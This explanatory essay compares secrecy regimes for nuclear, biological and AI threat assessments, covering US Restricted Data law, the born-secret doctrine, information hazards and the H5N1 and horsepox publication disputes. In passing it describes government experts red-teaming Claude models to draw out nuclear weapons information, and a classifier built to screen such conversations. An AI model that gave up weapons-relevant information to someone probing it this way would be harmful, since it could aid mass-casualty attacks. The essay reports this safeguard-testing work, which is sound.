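# Sharing nuclear, biological and AI threat assessments under three different secrecy regimes

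## Threat assessments and the secrets they contain

A threat assessment is a judgement, with supporting evidence, of who could cause what harm, how they could do it and how likely it is. Governments write them about foreign armies and terrorist groups, health agencies about outbreaks, and AI companies about their own models. Much of their content is secret, and the secrecy rules differ by hazard. US law makes information on nuclear weapon design secret. Biologists hold back some dangerous findings under norms they dispute. AI companies keep the inner details of their models as business secrets, and the US government now classifies some tests of those models.

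These differences would matter most to a combined body responsible for nuclear, biological and AI risks, with states as members and firms as participants. No such body exists, and *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) describes a fragmented field with no central body. Predictions of how a combined body would handle secrets must therefore draw on international organisations that already keep secrets for their members, arrangements between governments and AI companies, and the formal theory of access control, which deals with who may read what.

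### Conclusion, evidence and source

An assessment has three parts that can be released or withheld separately. The conclusion is the judgement itself. The technical evidence is whatever would persuade a specialist, such as a measurement, a laboratory protocol or a test record. The source is the person, instrument or organisation that supplied the evidence. A government may publish a conclusion but withhold the evidence, or show an ally the evidence without identifying the informant.

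In the first week of December 2026, the public learned the conclusion of a threat assessment without its evidence and with only a vague idea of its source. On December 2 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. A day later Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms. He said that his agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and that questions about who had made it were "for NSA".

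On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) revealed in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact timelines of discovery. They gave no reason for withholding the timelines, though a date might help an outsider guess which model found the weaknesses.

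Readers could act on this conclusion without seeing the evidence because it came with an instruction to move to the newer encryption standards. They can rarely do the same with weapons assessments. A health ministry that hears only that "the risk has risen" does not know what to stockpile and cannot tell a sound warning from a self-serving one.

### Could this model help a small group build a weapon?

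The question of whether a particular AI model could help a small group build a nuclear or biological weapon involves all three kinds of secret, and nobody has the whole answer.

The weapons laboratories handle the nuclear part, because a company's staff cannot tell whether its model's instructions for building a bomb are correct, and the people who know are not free to tell them. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* acknowledges that the sensitivity of weapons information makes these risks hard for a private company to evaluate alone. From April 2024 the company worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) described a pilot programme in which NNSA experts "red-teamed" Claude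 3 Sonnet (tried to make it give up dangerous information) and then its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, even the overall conclusion, because the testing was sensitive. There is a case for withholding the conclusion, since confirming that a model gave up dangerous information would show a would-be bomb maker which model to use.

Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a list of nuclear risk indicators that the government wrote at a classification level that allowed officials to share it with the company's staff. Classification is a government's legal marking of information as secret, which limits who may read it. The staff turned the list into a classifier, a computer program that sorts text into categories such as harmful and benign. Anthropic ran hundreds of invented prompts through the classifier, and the NNSA checked the scores against the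 expected labels. Anthropic reports 96% accuracy in preliminary testing. That figure measures how well the classifier tells worrying nuclear conversations from innocent ones, not how much help the model could give to someone whose questions got through.

The knowledge needed for a biological weapon is far more scattered. People in universities, hospitals, public health laboratories and companies hold it, and much of it is already published. Biologists can add practical judgement about which published protocols work and which steps beginners get wrong. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026), a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, cites a benchmark study in which AI models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, but cautions that the benchmark measures knowledge, not weaponization. Judging the gap between the two takes someone who has grown viruses. Hersman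 adds that demonstrable cases of biological misuse are rare, which leaves assessors with little history to check forecasts against.

An AI company knows how it trained its model, how the model behaves with its safeguards off, and what users have tried to get out of it. Companies publish some of their conclusions, as Anthropic did on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. Outsiders can check only part of such a document. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results for these two 2026 models. Some of those results depended on internal testing frameworks or proprietary methods, and others on very large computing budgets or settings the public cannot use. Simula noted that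 the whole industry works in much the same way, and that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google did on some points.

Finding out whether the "small group" in the question exists, and what it wants, is a job for intelligence agencies, although a company may see signs of it in its users' prompts. Hersman thinks companies need threat intelligence from the agencies to design safeguards against real adversaries, and agencies need companies to report suspicious users quickly. She proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center inside the US government to connect the two.

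Suppose an assessor concludes that, with its safeguards removed, the model would save a team of five several months of work on a pathogen but give no real help with a bomb. The claim about the bomb relies on weapons data, and the estimate of months saved relies on a protocol that no careful biologist wants published. The company's private tests showed what happens when the safeguards are removed, and the detail about a team of five may come from an informant. Four different parties therefore have reason to object to disclosing the evidence behind this conclusion.

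### Clearance, trade secrets and other basic terms

A clearance is a government's decision, after a background check, to trust a person with secrets up to a certain level. Even within that level, the rule of need to know lets a cleared person see a document only if the job requires it, so a physicist who works on warheads is not entitled to see the names of informants. Hersman expects clearing AI company staff to remain slow, and the cleared group to stay small and include only US citizens. She would supplement clearances with one-time read-ons, in which officials brief someone on a single matter without giving wider access.

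Originator control is the rule that whoever supplied information must agree before it is passed on. If Britain gives the United States a report, the United States needs British permission to show it to Japan. Whitehouse's remark that some questions were "for NSA" is consistent with this practice. His agency had received the discovery from the Americans and left it to them to say more.

Companies rely on a different protection, trade secret law, which covers commercially valuable information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A firm that shares a secret carelessly can lose the protection altogether, so a firm that hesitates to share one with an international body may be following its lawyers' advice.

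An AI company's most valuable secret is usually its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. The weights are a very large computer file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model on suitable computers without understanding how the company produced it.

### Four harms that secrecy guards against

People keep secrets for different reasons, and a rule that suits one reason may be useless for another.

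Someone may copy a dangerous method. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) named this kind of danger an "information hazard", which is a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A recipe that fails is not a hazard in this sense, because the information is false. Once a working method has spread, no one can withdraw it.

A target may learn from disclosed intelligence how it is being watched. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, give an example from the wars in the former Yugoslavia. Germany released drone photographs that alerted Serbian leaders, who could then return to the killing fields, destroy the mass graves and scatter the evidence. The photographs did harm by revealing what the drones could see, even though they contained nothing that would help anyone build a weapon. Carnegie and Carson also describe how,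 if a government publishes satellite photographs of a hidden nuclear site, other states with something to hide may move their work underground.

A leak may help a firm's competitors. Carnegie and Carson point out that rivals can react to a firm's private economic details in ways that damage its prospects. For an AI company, those details might be a training method or the results of a failed experiment. A firm that expects such a leak will refuse to share, even though the leak may harm no one else and might benefit customers.

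Finally, someone may steal a model and use it. A stolen model is a working tool, whereas someone who copied a method would still have to carry it out. The thief also avoids the classifiers that screen conversations and the bans on suspicious accounts, because these operate on the company's own systems. An assessment hardly ever needs to contain the model's weights, but it may well describe how the company guards them, and an assessor may ask for a copy to test.

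Carnegie and Carson define sensitive information as private information whose wide spread would let others change their behaviour in ways that harm the discloser. This definition fits secrets that would alert a watched target or help a competitor, and it explains why states and firms keep such secrets without being urged to. When they also want to inform others, they face what Carnegie and Carson call a disclosure dilemma. The definition is a poor fit for dangerous methods that others could copy. A biologist who publishes one may suffer no harm and may even win a reputation by it, while strangers bear the risk. Self-interest is therefore not enough to keep these methods secret, and secrecy has to depend on conscience or an outside rule.

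One finding can also create more than one risk. In the cryptography case, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the findings, which guards against copying, and tightened security around their most capable models, which guards against theft. Neither step could keep the weaknesses hidden for good. The companies noted that laboratories outside the United States also do such research, and said that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

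### Five questions for any secrecy regime

The same five questions apply to nuclear data, biological findings and AI models:

1. What makes the information secret? It may be a statute, an official's decision, a contract or nothing more than an author's restraint.
2. Who decides? The person with the power to withhold may be a civil servant, a journal editor or a company executive, and each of them worries about different things.
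3. Who may read it? The parties allowed to read a given piece of information are its reader set.
4. What is the penalty for telling? Prison and a colleague's disapproval deter people to very different degrees.
5. How does the secrecy end? An official may lift it or a rival may discover the same thing independently, and some secrets have no end date at all.

Hersman observes that a laboratory can face civil penalties and criminal liability for sharing findings covered by export controls, so staying silent is safer even when the laboratory wants to warn somebody.

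### What existing proposals provide for

Several authors have proposed handling the three hazards within one institution, or at least under one strategy. The European Leadership Network's policy handbook *How to save the world* (2025) treats nuclear weapons, biological threats, disruptive technologies and climate change as interconnected and calls for a comprehensive international approach.

The Millennium Project's *Proposed UN Office of Strategic Threats* (2021) describes an office that would "centralize and coordinate information and strategic thinking on a global scale". The threats it covers include nuclear escalation, loss of control of future AI, and a lone individual with a weapon made by synthetic biology, along with asteroids and several more exotic dangers. The proposal contains nothing on secrecy, which is a large omission because the office's main work would be handling information.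 Later that year, the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, the Nobel laureate Oscar Arias and others sent the UN Secretary-General an open letter asking for a feasibility study (The Millennium Project, 2021).

The Future of Humanity Institute (2017) came closer to the difficulty. Its report on existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival, outlines a UN office that would support research, connect it with the UN bodies that coordinate between states, and raise the alarm about new dangers. The outline includes no rules for receiving or keeping secrets. Elsewhere, however, the institute warns that officials appointed to speak for future generations may lack the security clearance to engage with all of a government's work. It also warns that joint planning for engineered pandemics may oblige states to reveal their biosecurity capabilities, so thorough planning may be possible only among states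 with deep strategic trust. Both warnings would also apply to the proposed office. The institute considered an international agreement among publishers to respect decisions not to publish dangerous research, but dropped it from the final recommendations.

*The Intergovernmental Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks* is the most detailed of these designs. It proposes a UN panel, modelled in part on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, with possible task forces on nuclear weapons, biosecurity and AI. The task forces would review existing literature and do no original research. Delegates from every participating country would see the second drafts, and the panel would post all expert reviewers' comments online without their names. The design makes no provision for classified material or company secrets, and hardly needs one, because the panel would read only what its authors can cite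 openly. On the question of the AI model and the small group, the panel could read the company's system card and Simula's criticism of another system card, but not what the NNSA found.

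## Nuclear weapons data: secret by law from the start

Physicists kept nuclear secrets before any government asked them to. In 1939 and 1940, Leo Szilard and other scientists in the United States, many of them refugees, pressed their colleagues to withhold papers on uranium fission because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, thinks the most important withheld paper was probably one on carbon. It reported that graphite would work well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it.

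After the war, Congress replaced voluntary restraint with a statute. Quist describes the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor as the only US statutes to set up a programme for restricting the spread of information. The 1954 Act is still in force and appears in the U.S. Code under *The Public Health and Welfare*. It still refers to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that first ran the system, but the Department of Energy now exercises the commission's powers over secrecy.

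### What the Act makes secret

The Act controls a category of information called Restricted Data. Congress defined it as all data concerning:

1. the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
2. the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium; or
3. the use of that material to produce energy.

The category leaves out data that officials have declassified or moved to another category. It has no exception for work done outside government.

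Under the doctrine known as "born secret" or "born classified", nuclear weapons data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. The National Academies contrast this with national security information, the ordinary category that covers military plans and intelligence sources, which requires a government official to take an affirmative step. According to Quist, the doctrine's reasoning was that a new discovery might matter so much to national security that it had to be controlled immediately. An early draft of the 1946 Act would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators could not find a workable line between the two, so the final version controlled both.

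The Act forbids communicating Restricted Data to people who lack authority to receive it, but it does not forbid producing it. Quist points out the odd result that an inventor without a clearance could write down an original idea and then have no right to possess the paper.

The Department of Energy's rules, in eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), are milder than the doctrine. New information that fits the definition is only presumed secret until the department's Director of Classification decides. To classify it, the director must expect its release to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security", and must leave it unclassified if there is significant doubt. For information that a private person or firm produced without a government contract, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can make the decision, and only in writing. The department must then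 publish a notice of the decision, but need not reveal any details. Quist dates the first decision of this kind to June 2001, when the Secretary classified privately generated information about SILEX, a laser process for separating isotopes.

The doctrine is hard to reconcile with these rules, because private data that is born secret would not need the Secretary's signature. Quist favours the reading that such data is secret automatically, and doubts that the Act gives officials the discretion they have written into their rules. Whether a company's own files are secret without a signature depends on which reading is correct.

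For decades the government avoided the problem by asking for voluntary cooperation. In March 1950 the commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies stopped their private research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, after a similar request.

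### Clearances, other categories and penalties

Before anyone may see Restricted Data, investigators must report on the person's "character, associations, and loyalty". People with a Q clearance can see any level of the data if they need it for their work. After 1954 the commission added the L clearance, whose holders could see only the lowest level, Confidential.

Soldiers who handle nuclear weapons need some of this information too, and putting all of them through the special clearance system would be slow. The Departments of Energy and Defense can therefore jointly move data that mainly concerns military use into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which people with ordinary military clearances may read. Despite its name, this information is still classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”* reports that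 an Energy Department official said the category included some of the most sensitive design information, such as how weapons are armed and fuzed. Officials could not move such data back to Restricted Data until Congress gave them that power in 2013.

Information about another country's bomb also falls within the definition. That would be awkward for intelligence agencies, so the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence can jointly move it into a third category, transclassified foreign nuclear information, and protect it much like other intelligence. They cannot do this with data on the British and Canadian programmes. An evaluation that relies on American Restricted Data also stays in the stricter category unless officials specifically transfer it. A satellite photograph of a foreign enrichment plant might therefore be shared through ordinary intelligence channels, while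 an American weapon designer's opinion on whether a foreign warhead would work could not, even though the opinion may be more useful for a threat assessment.

The penalties depend on state of mind. Under the U.S. Code, someone who discloses Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or to secure an advantage to any foreign nation, can go to prison for life. Someone who only has "reason to believe" that the data will serve either purpose faces up to ten years. A separate section, *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, applies to current and former government employees, contractors and licensees. They commit an offence if they knowingly pass the data to an unauthorised person, and prosecutors do not have to prove a harmful purpose.

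The words "any foreign nation" matter a great deal for an international body because the Act has no exception for friendly nations. An American who gave weapons data to a colleague from an allied country, in order to help that country, could commit the most serious form of the offence without intending any harm to the United States.

Prosecutors seldom use these provisions. Mark and Scher (2025) explain in *Governing AI R&D* that a trial may force the government to reveal more secrets, and that even leaks of Restricted Data often lead to charges under the Espionage Act instead. When the authorities arrested Ben-Ami Kadish in 2008 for giving Israel documents that included Restricted Data, they charged him with espionage.

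### How the secrecy ends

Other official secrets can be declassified automatically after a set time, but documents containing Restricted Data stay secret until the Energy Department decides that publication would cause no undue risk. The 1946 test was stricter and allowed publication only if it would not adversely affect defence and security at all. By changing the test to "undue risk", Congress let officials accept a small danger for a larger benefit.

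Under federal regulations in the eCFR, officials consider whether the information is already widely known, whether it would help an adversary or terrorist group make a weapon, and whether its release would damage foreign relations. They also weigh the benefits of publication for public debate and economic growth. The department reviews its classification guides at least every five years, and any member of the public may propose declassification. The Defense Department must also agree to declassify data about military use, and the president settles disagreements.

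Under the rules, basic physics, the general effects of nuclear explosions, and the dates, places and approximate yields of American tests are presumed unclassified, but detailed weapon designs are presumed classified, even for weapons retired long ago.

Leaked information remains classified. If the disclosure looks authoritative, the department will consider declassification, but in the meantime people with access must not confirm or correct what has appeared, because their comments would reveal which of the many published accounts is accurate. Threat assessors need that same information. If a terrorist group is circulating a bomb design copied from the internet, for example, the American experts best able to dismiss it as useless may not be free to do so in front of uncleared colleagues.

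### The hydrogen bomb article and the student's design

The born secret doctrine has had one serious test in court. In 1979 the writer Howard Morland interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and wrote an article for the magazine *The Progressive* entitled "The H-Bomb Secret: How we got it – why we're telling it". The department sued to stop publication. As Zhang and Henderson recount in *AI "Born Secret"?*, the government's central argument conceded that the nuclear science was in the public domain but held that the danger lay in explaining "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

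This argument has some merit. A hundred facts scattered through a library are less useful to a bomb maker than the same facts in the right order, with the false leads removed. The department's present rules likewise recognize that two unclassified facts can make a classified statement when combined in a particular way, and that a large collection of unclassified items can too. But an author working from public sources cannot reliably tell when a combination has become secret, because the guides that would settle the question are closed to the public.

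Stopping publication in advance is a prior restraint, which American courts strongly disfavour. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under the standard from that case, as Mark and Scher describe it, a court may stop publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the nation or its people. District judge Robert Warren found the hydrogen bomb article dangerous enough and granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred publication while the case went on.

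The government dropped the suit after another newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter containing essentially the same information. Both sides can claim something from the case, because the government did persuade a judge to stop a magazine from publishing the information, but the order lasted only until it appeared elsewhere. No appeal court ruled on the injunction, and a district court's decision does not bind other courts. The Supreme Court has never considered the doctrine. Quist knows of no other lawsuit over Restricted Data against a private party who refused to comply.

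The case of John Aristotle Phillips is a cleaner test because he had no insiders to interview. In 1976 Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who described himself as a below-average physics student, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. If that was legally correct, the Act applied to what a student had worked out himself even though nothing had leaked, but no judge examined the question.

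A paper design is a long way from a working bomb, and Phillips had no plutonium. He wanted to show that plutonium needed better protection, arguing, "If I could design a bomb, almost any intelligent person could." Secrecy could keep his paper out of circulation, but it could do little to stop another student from working out a similar design from the same library sources.

### How the data lawfully reaches another state

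Congress wrote the Act's ban on sharing as a temporary measure. The United States may not exchange Restricted Data with other nations, except by routes set out in the Act, until an international arrangement provides "effective and enforceable" safeguards against the destructive use of atomic energy. More than seventy years later the ban still applies, and the U.S. Code provides four exceptions to it, the last added in 1994.

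| Route | Who may receive the data | What it may cover | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil cooperation | Another nation | Civilian reactors, production of nuclear material, health and safety | Nothing on weapon design or fabrication |
| Defence planning | Another nation, or a regional defence organisation to which the United States belongs | Defence plans, training, enemy capabilities, compatible delivery systems | Recipient must contribute substantially to mutual defence |
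| Weapons and military reactors | Another nation | Data needed to improve the recipient's own weapons, and data on military reactors | Recipient must contribute substantially to mutual defence and, for weapons data, have already made substantial progress on weapons |
| Arms control | Another nation | Accounting for weapons and material, treaty verification, common standards for classification | Must promote the security of both nations without unreasonable risk |

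Each route requires a formal agreement for cooperation. Formerly Restricted Data, too, can go abroad only under a defence planning or arms control agreement.

The legal route for sharing weapons data dates from amendments of July 2, 1958, and the United States and Britain signed their Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. Britain had tested its first atomic bomb in 1952 and its first hydrogen bombs in 1957, so it could meet the requirement of substantial progress in developing nuclear weapons. This condition limits proliferation by letting the United States help a country improve its bomb only after that country has done most of the development alone. The agreement also includes originator control, so neither country may pass the other's information to third countries or international organisations without permission.

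NATO uses the defence planning route. Under an agreement its members signed in 1964, American and British atomic information released to the alliance carries the marking ATOMAL in addition to its usual NATO secrecy level. Staff need specific authorisation to read it, beyond their ordinary NATO clearance.

Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also bars the nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone, or in any way helping a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. It does not mention information, but giving such a state a weapon design would plainly be assistance. Article I allows exchanges between two nuclear-weapon states, such as the United States and Britain, and talks with non-nuclear allies that do not help them make or acquire a weapon.

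In France, by contrast, an official must classify information before it becomes a national defence secret, so a private physicist's notes are not automatically secret. France's heritage code, however, permanently closes public archives whose release could spread information on how to design, make, use or locate nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. This rule treats biological and nuclear weapons alike, but it applies only to public records, whereas the American statute covers nuclear data wherever it is held, including in private hands.

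### What an international secretariat could receive

By default, the United States could not share Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data with a secretariat whose staff came from many states. None of the four routes names a worldwide organisation as a recipient. A separate section of the Act allows civil cooperation with a group of nations, but not the sharing of weapon designs. The International Atomic Energy Agency has confidentiality rules that protect what states tell its inspectors, but it has no general right to American weapons data either.

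The defence planning route comes closest to what a combined body would need, since Congress expressly allowed sharing to evaluate "the capabilities of potential enemies", which is effectively a threat assessment. But it assumes a group of allies assessing somebody outside the group, whereas a body that included both the United States and Russia would have the potential enemy as a member.

Hiring people who already hold clearances would not solve the problem. An American official on loan to the secretariat might keep a Q clearance and read a weapons report at an American embassy, but could not describe it to a Brazilian colleague. A British colleague could see only information shared under an agreement with Britain and relevant to their job. If the secretariat's director came from a country with no such agreement, they might be unable to read the evidence behind a report issued in their own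 name.

The arms control route is the most promising basis for a wider arrangement. The United States could make separate agreements with several countries and give each the data needed to verify the same treaty. It could also share data to agree on international standards for classifying weapons information, which a combined body would badly need. The secretariat might coordinate this work without holding the data itself. For each agreement, the president would still have to find that the exchange promoted the security of both countries, and Article I would still bar the United States from helping most countries design weapons.

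The secretariat is left with declassified science, conclusions that reveal no protected data, and intelligence on foreign programmes, provided officials have moved that intelligence out of the Restricted Data category and the supplier agrees to share it. With these, it could track where nuclear material has gone missing and which groups are looking for it, but it could not check for itself whether a particular design would explode.

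### Could an AI model contain Restricted Data?

Because the Act covers data no matter who produced it, Zhang and Henderson argue that it could also cover what an AI model produces. If a model gives a user instructions for building a nuclear bomb, they say, the developer may be communicating Restricted Data, even if the model assembled the answer from public sources. The Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could issue a subpoena to examine the model's outputs.

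This part of the argument follows from the *Progressive* case, but it covers less than it may seem to. Much of what a model can repeat about nuclear physics is declassified, and a textbook paragraph does not become secret when a model reproduces it. The Act would matter where an answer supplied a protected detail or combined public facts into something protected. The department's rule on private information is a further obstacle. If the Secretary must sign a written decision before private data becomes Restricted Data, the department cannot apply the rule answer by answer. The Secretary would have to classify a whole type of output in advance and tell companies enough about it for them to comply.

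Zhang and Henderson suggest that if a developer publishes a model's weights and users can retrieve nuclear secrets from them, the weights, or the responsible part of them, might be born secret from the moment training encoded the information. For a closed model, whose developer can filter the answers, they suggest that only the outputs might be secret. The distinction makes practical sense because a company can repair a filter but cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded.

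Under the statute, a nuclear weapon blueprint in a safe is still Restricted Data, because the safe only reduces the chance that someone will read it. By the same logic, if an AI company's model weights contain Restricted Data, a filter does not change their status. Every engineer with access to the weights would then need a clearance, and the company might be breaking the law before releasing anything. Filters are more relevant to whether anyone has communicated the data than to whether the weights contain it.

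It is also unclear what it means for weights to contain a secret. If a model has memorised a passage from a leaked document, the comparison with a blueprint is fair. The comparison is weaker if the model works out a design from ordinary physics, as Phillips did. The government may have classified his paper, but nobody suggested that Phillips himself was classified. Zhang and Henderson raise this difficulty when they ask at what point an AI system doing its own research with outside tools has produced something born classified. When they wrote, models were approaching the ability of an undergraduate physicist. Models have since passed that level, which makes reasoning from open science a more pressing case than memorised leaks.

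Intent is another weak point. To be convicted of the main offence, a developer must at least have had reason to believe the data would be used to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation. Zhang and Henderson observe that Judge Warren seemed to assume this once the government had shown the article could do harm. They suggest that a court might treat developers similarly, especially those who have warned publicly about nuclear risks from their models. Anthropic, for instance, wrote in October 2024 that it was "substantially closer to such risks" than a year before.

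The analogy is weak because Warren was deciding whether to delay an article he could read, while a criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt about a file nobody can read. A general warning about future models is poor evidence that a company knew what a particular model contained. If courts did accept it, companies that published frank threat assessments would be providing evidence against themselves, and their lawyers would soon advise them to publish less.

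A US *Memorandum on Advancing the United States* directed the Energy Department to build the capacity to test models for nuclear risks, "including using restricted data". A developer who learned from such a test that its model revealed weapons secrets, and released it anyway, would find it hard to plead ignorance. The developer might still not know which answers had raised concern, since explaining them could require a clearance. Classifiers built from government indicators, like the one Anthropic made with the National Nuclear Security Administration, are one way around this problem.

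Mark and Scher expect courts to apply First Amendment protection to text that people use a model to write, as an extension of the user's own speech, and to the human-readable algorithms used in training. They think that weights probably fall outside the First Amendment, because people do not use billions of numbers to exchange ideas. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable version of a program. In *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about encryption software, the appeal court did not extend protection to object code. They admit that the precedent is not binding and that the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech.

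If Zhang and Henderson are right, the government would face different legal obstacles in restricting a model's outputs and its weights. A bomb recipe in a model's answer looks very much like Restricted Data, but an order against communicating it would restrain speech. A ban on releasing weights would raise fewer free-speech problems, but the government would first have to show that the weights contained Restricted Data. It would still have a better case for restricting outputs than for restricting AI research in general, because courts want hard evidence of danger, as Mark and Scher stress, and the effects of nuclear weapons are not in dispute. Mark and Scher see the Act as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research, but conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law to allow it.

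For now, Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds for when a model raises a nuclear secrecy question, and to give smaller developers a proper way to ask. They argue that private conversations with officials may work for a few large companies, but not for everyone who will soon be able to build such a model.

Zhang and Henderson also doubt that restricting information is the right tool. Morland and Phillips both came into conflict with the Act using only public sources, and a capable model could help far less patient people piece together the same kind of information. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if ordinary users can reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps concentrate on later steps towards a weapon. The strongest candidate is the step Phillips had in mind in 1976, obtaining the fissile material, because even a bomb maker with a perfect design needs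 plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

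## Biological information hazards: restraint without an agreed rule

US law has no biological counterpart to Restricted Data. A virologist who learns how to make a virus spread more easily is usually free to publish the result. The Reagan administration decided in 1985 that the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and Germany's constitution protects freedom of research. Governments can still classify a biological finding or require an export licence for it, but *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) notes that critics consider both tools unsuitable for the life sciences.

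Part of the reason is that nuclear weapon design developed in government laboratories whose staff had clearances, whereas much of biology developed in universities, where scientists build careers by publishing. Universities seldom grant tenure for withheld papers, as Lewis and colleagues note, and funders increasingly require researchers to make their data public.

It is hard to draw a line around hazardous biological information because the same information can have medical uses. A description of how a drug works can help a chemist improve the drug or help someone alter a microbe to resist it. For years, US policy on dual-use research (research that can serve both good and harmful ends) covered only work that involved a listed pathogen and fell into one of seven categories of worrying experiment. Lewis and colleagues could easily imagine hazardous work outside that policy. A longer list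 would cover more of that work, but it would also cover a good deal of ordinary medical research.

Laboratories in dozens of countries study the same viruses, often with foreign funding, so a government that classified a finding at home could not stop a foreign team from publishing it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol and no rule on what scientists may publish, and it commits its members to the fullest possible exchange of biological information for peaceful purposes.

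### What makes information hazardous

Bostrom defines information hazards as risks from spreading true information. The definition is broad enough to cover a burglar's use of a street map, so he sorted the hazards by how they cause harm. Three of his types matter most here. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing out something already known, which signals that it is important.

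An editor can deal with a data hazard by cutting the sequence from a paper, but this doesn't remove the hazards that come from ideas or from drawing attention to a threat. Lewis and colleagues give two examples of attention doing harm. When the Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan concluded that they thought such weapons were useful and began developing its own. Decades later, American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological programme. This is a problem for anyone who writes threat assessments, because an attacker can use a ranked list of the most worrying pathogens to choose one, even if the list contains no laboratory detail.

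*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) limits its scope to "information hazards of concern", which are findings that someone could misuse with little or no modification to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security on a broad scale. This definition follows the US government's definition of dual-use research of concern.

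How hazardous a finding is also depends on what else is known and who might read it. Lewis and colleagues compare a weapon to a puzzle in which the hardest piece to discover is the most dangerous one to publish. That piece may be skill in a laboratory technique rather than an experimental result, and a published protocol can partly replace such skill. They also distinguish between kinds of attacker. Publishing an easily discovered fact does little harm if the likely attackers are a few sophisticated states, which probably know it already, but if they are many and unskilled, most of them might not be able to discover it alone.

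### The ferret papers, 2011–12

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made the H5N1 bird flu virus contagious between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but did not spread easily between people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who runs laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by a different method. The US government had funded the work. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

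The papers then went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government but cannot forbid anything. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The editors were willing to consider this if the government could get the missing details to scientists who needed them, for instance to recognise dangerous mutations in wild birds, but no system for doing so existed. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in such experiments, which lasted about a year.

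A meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO) in February favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because nobody could quickly set up restricted access under so many countries' laws. At the end of March the American board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six on Fouchier's. The Dutch government still required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his revised paper abroad, and granted one in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

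The export licence was the only step with the force of law, and it came from rules designed chiefly to control trade in sensitive goods and technology. The other steps relied on advice, negotiation or goodwill. The licence also came very late. Fouchier had presented his result at a conference before the board saw it, and the dispute made the papers famous. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public dispute over a finding reveals to bad actors which approaches experts fear, and gives scientists who want notoriety a reason to provoke one.

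The US government responded by moving its checks to an earlier stage. In March 2012 it issued a policy for reviewing dual-use research that it funds, and it later added reviews for pathogens that might cause pandemics. Atanda and colleagues cite an argument that the advisory board was meant to be on call for difficult cases, but that officials have rarely consulted it and it has offered no such help since the H5N1 dispute.

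### Horsepox, 2016–18

The second case involved no government panel of that kind. In 2016 David Evans and Ryan Noyce at the University of Alberta used pieces of DNA ordered commercially to rebuild the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox that scientists believe is extinct in nature. Horsepox is not known to harm people. Tonix, a pharmaceutical company, paid for the work, hoping it would lead to a safer smallpox vaccine.

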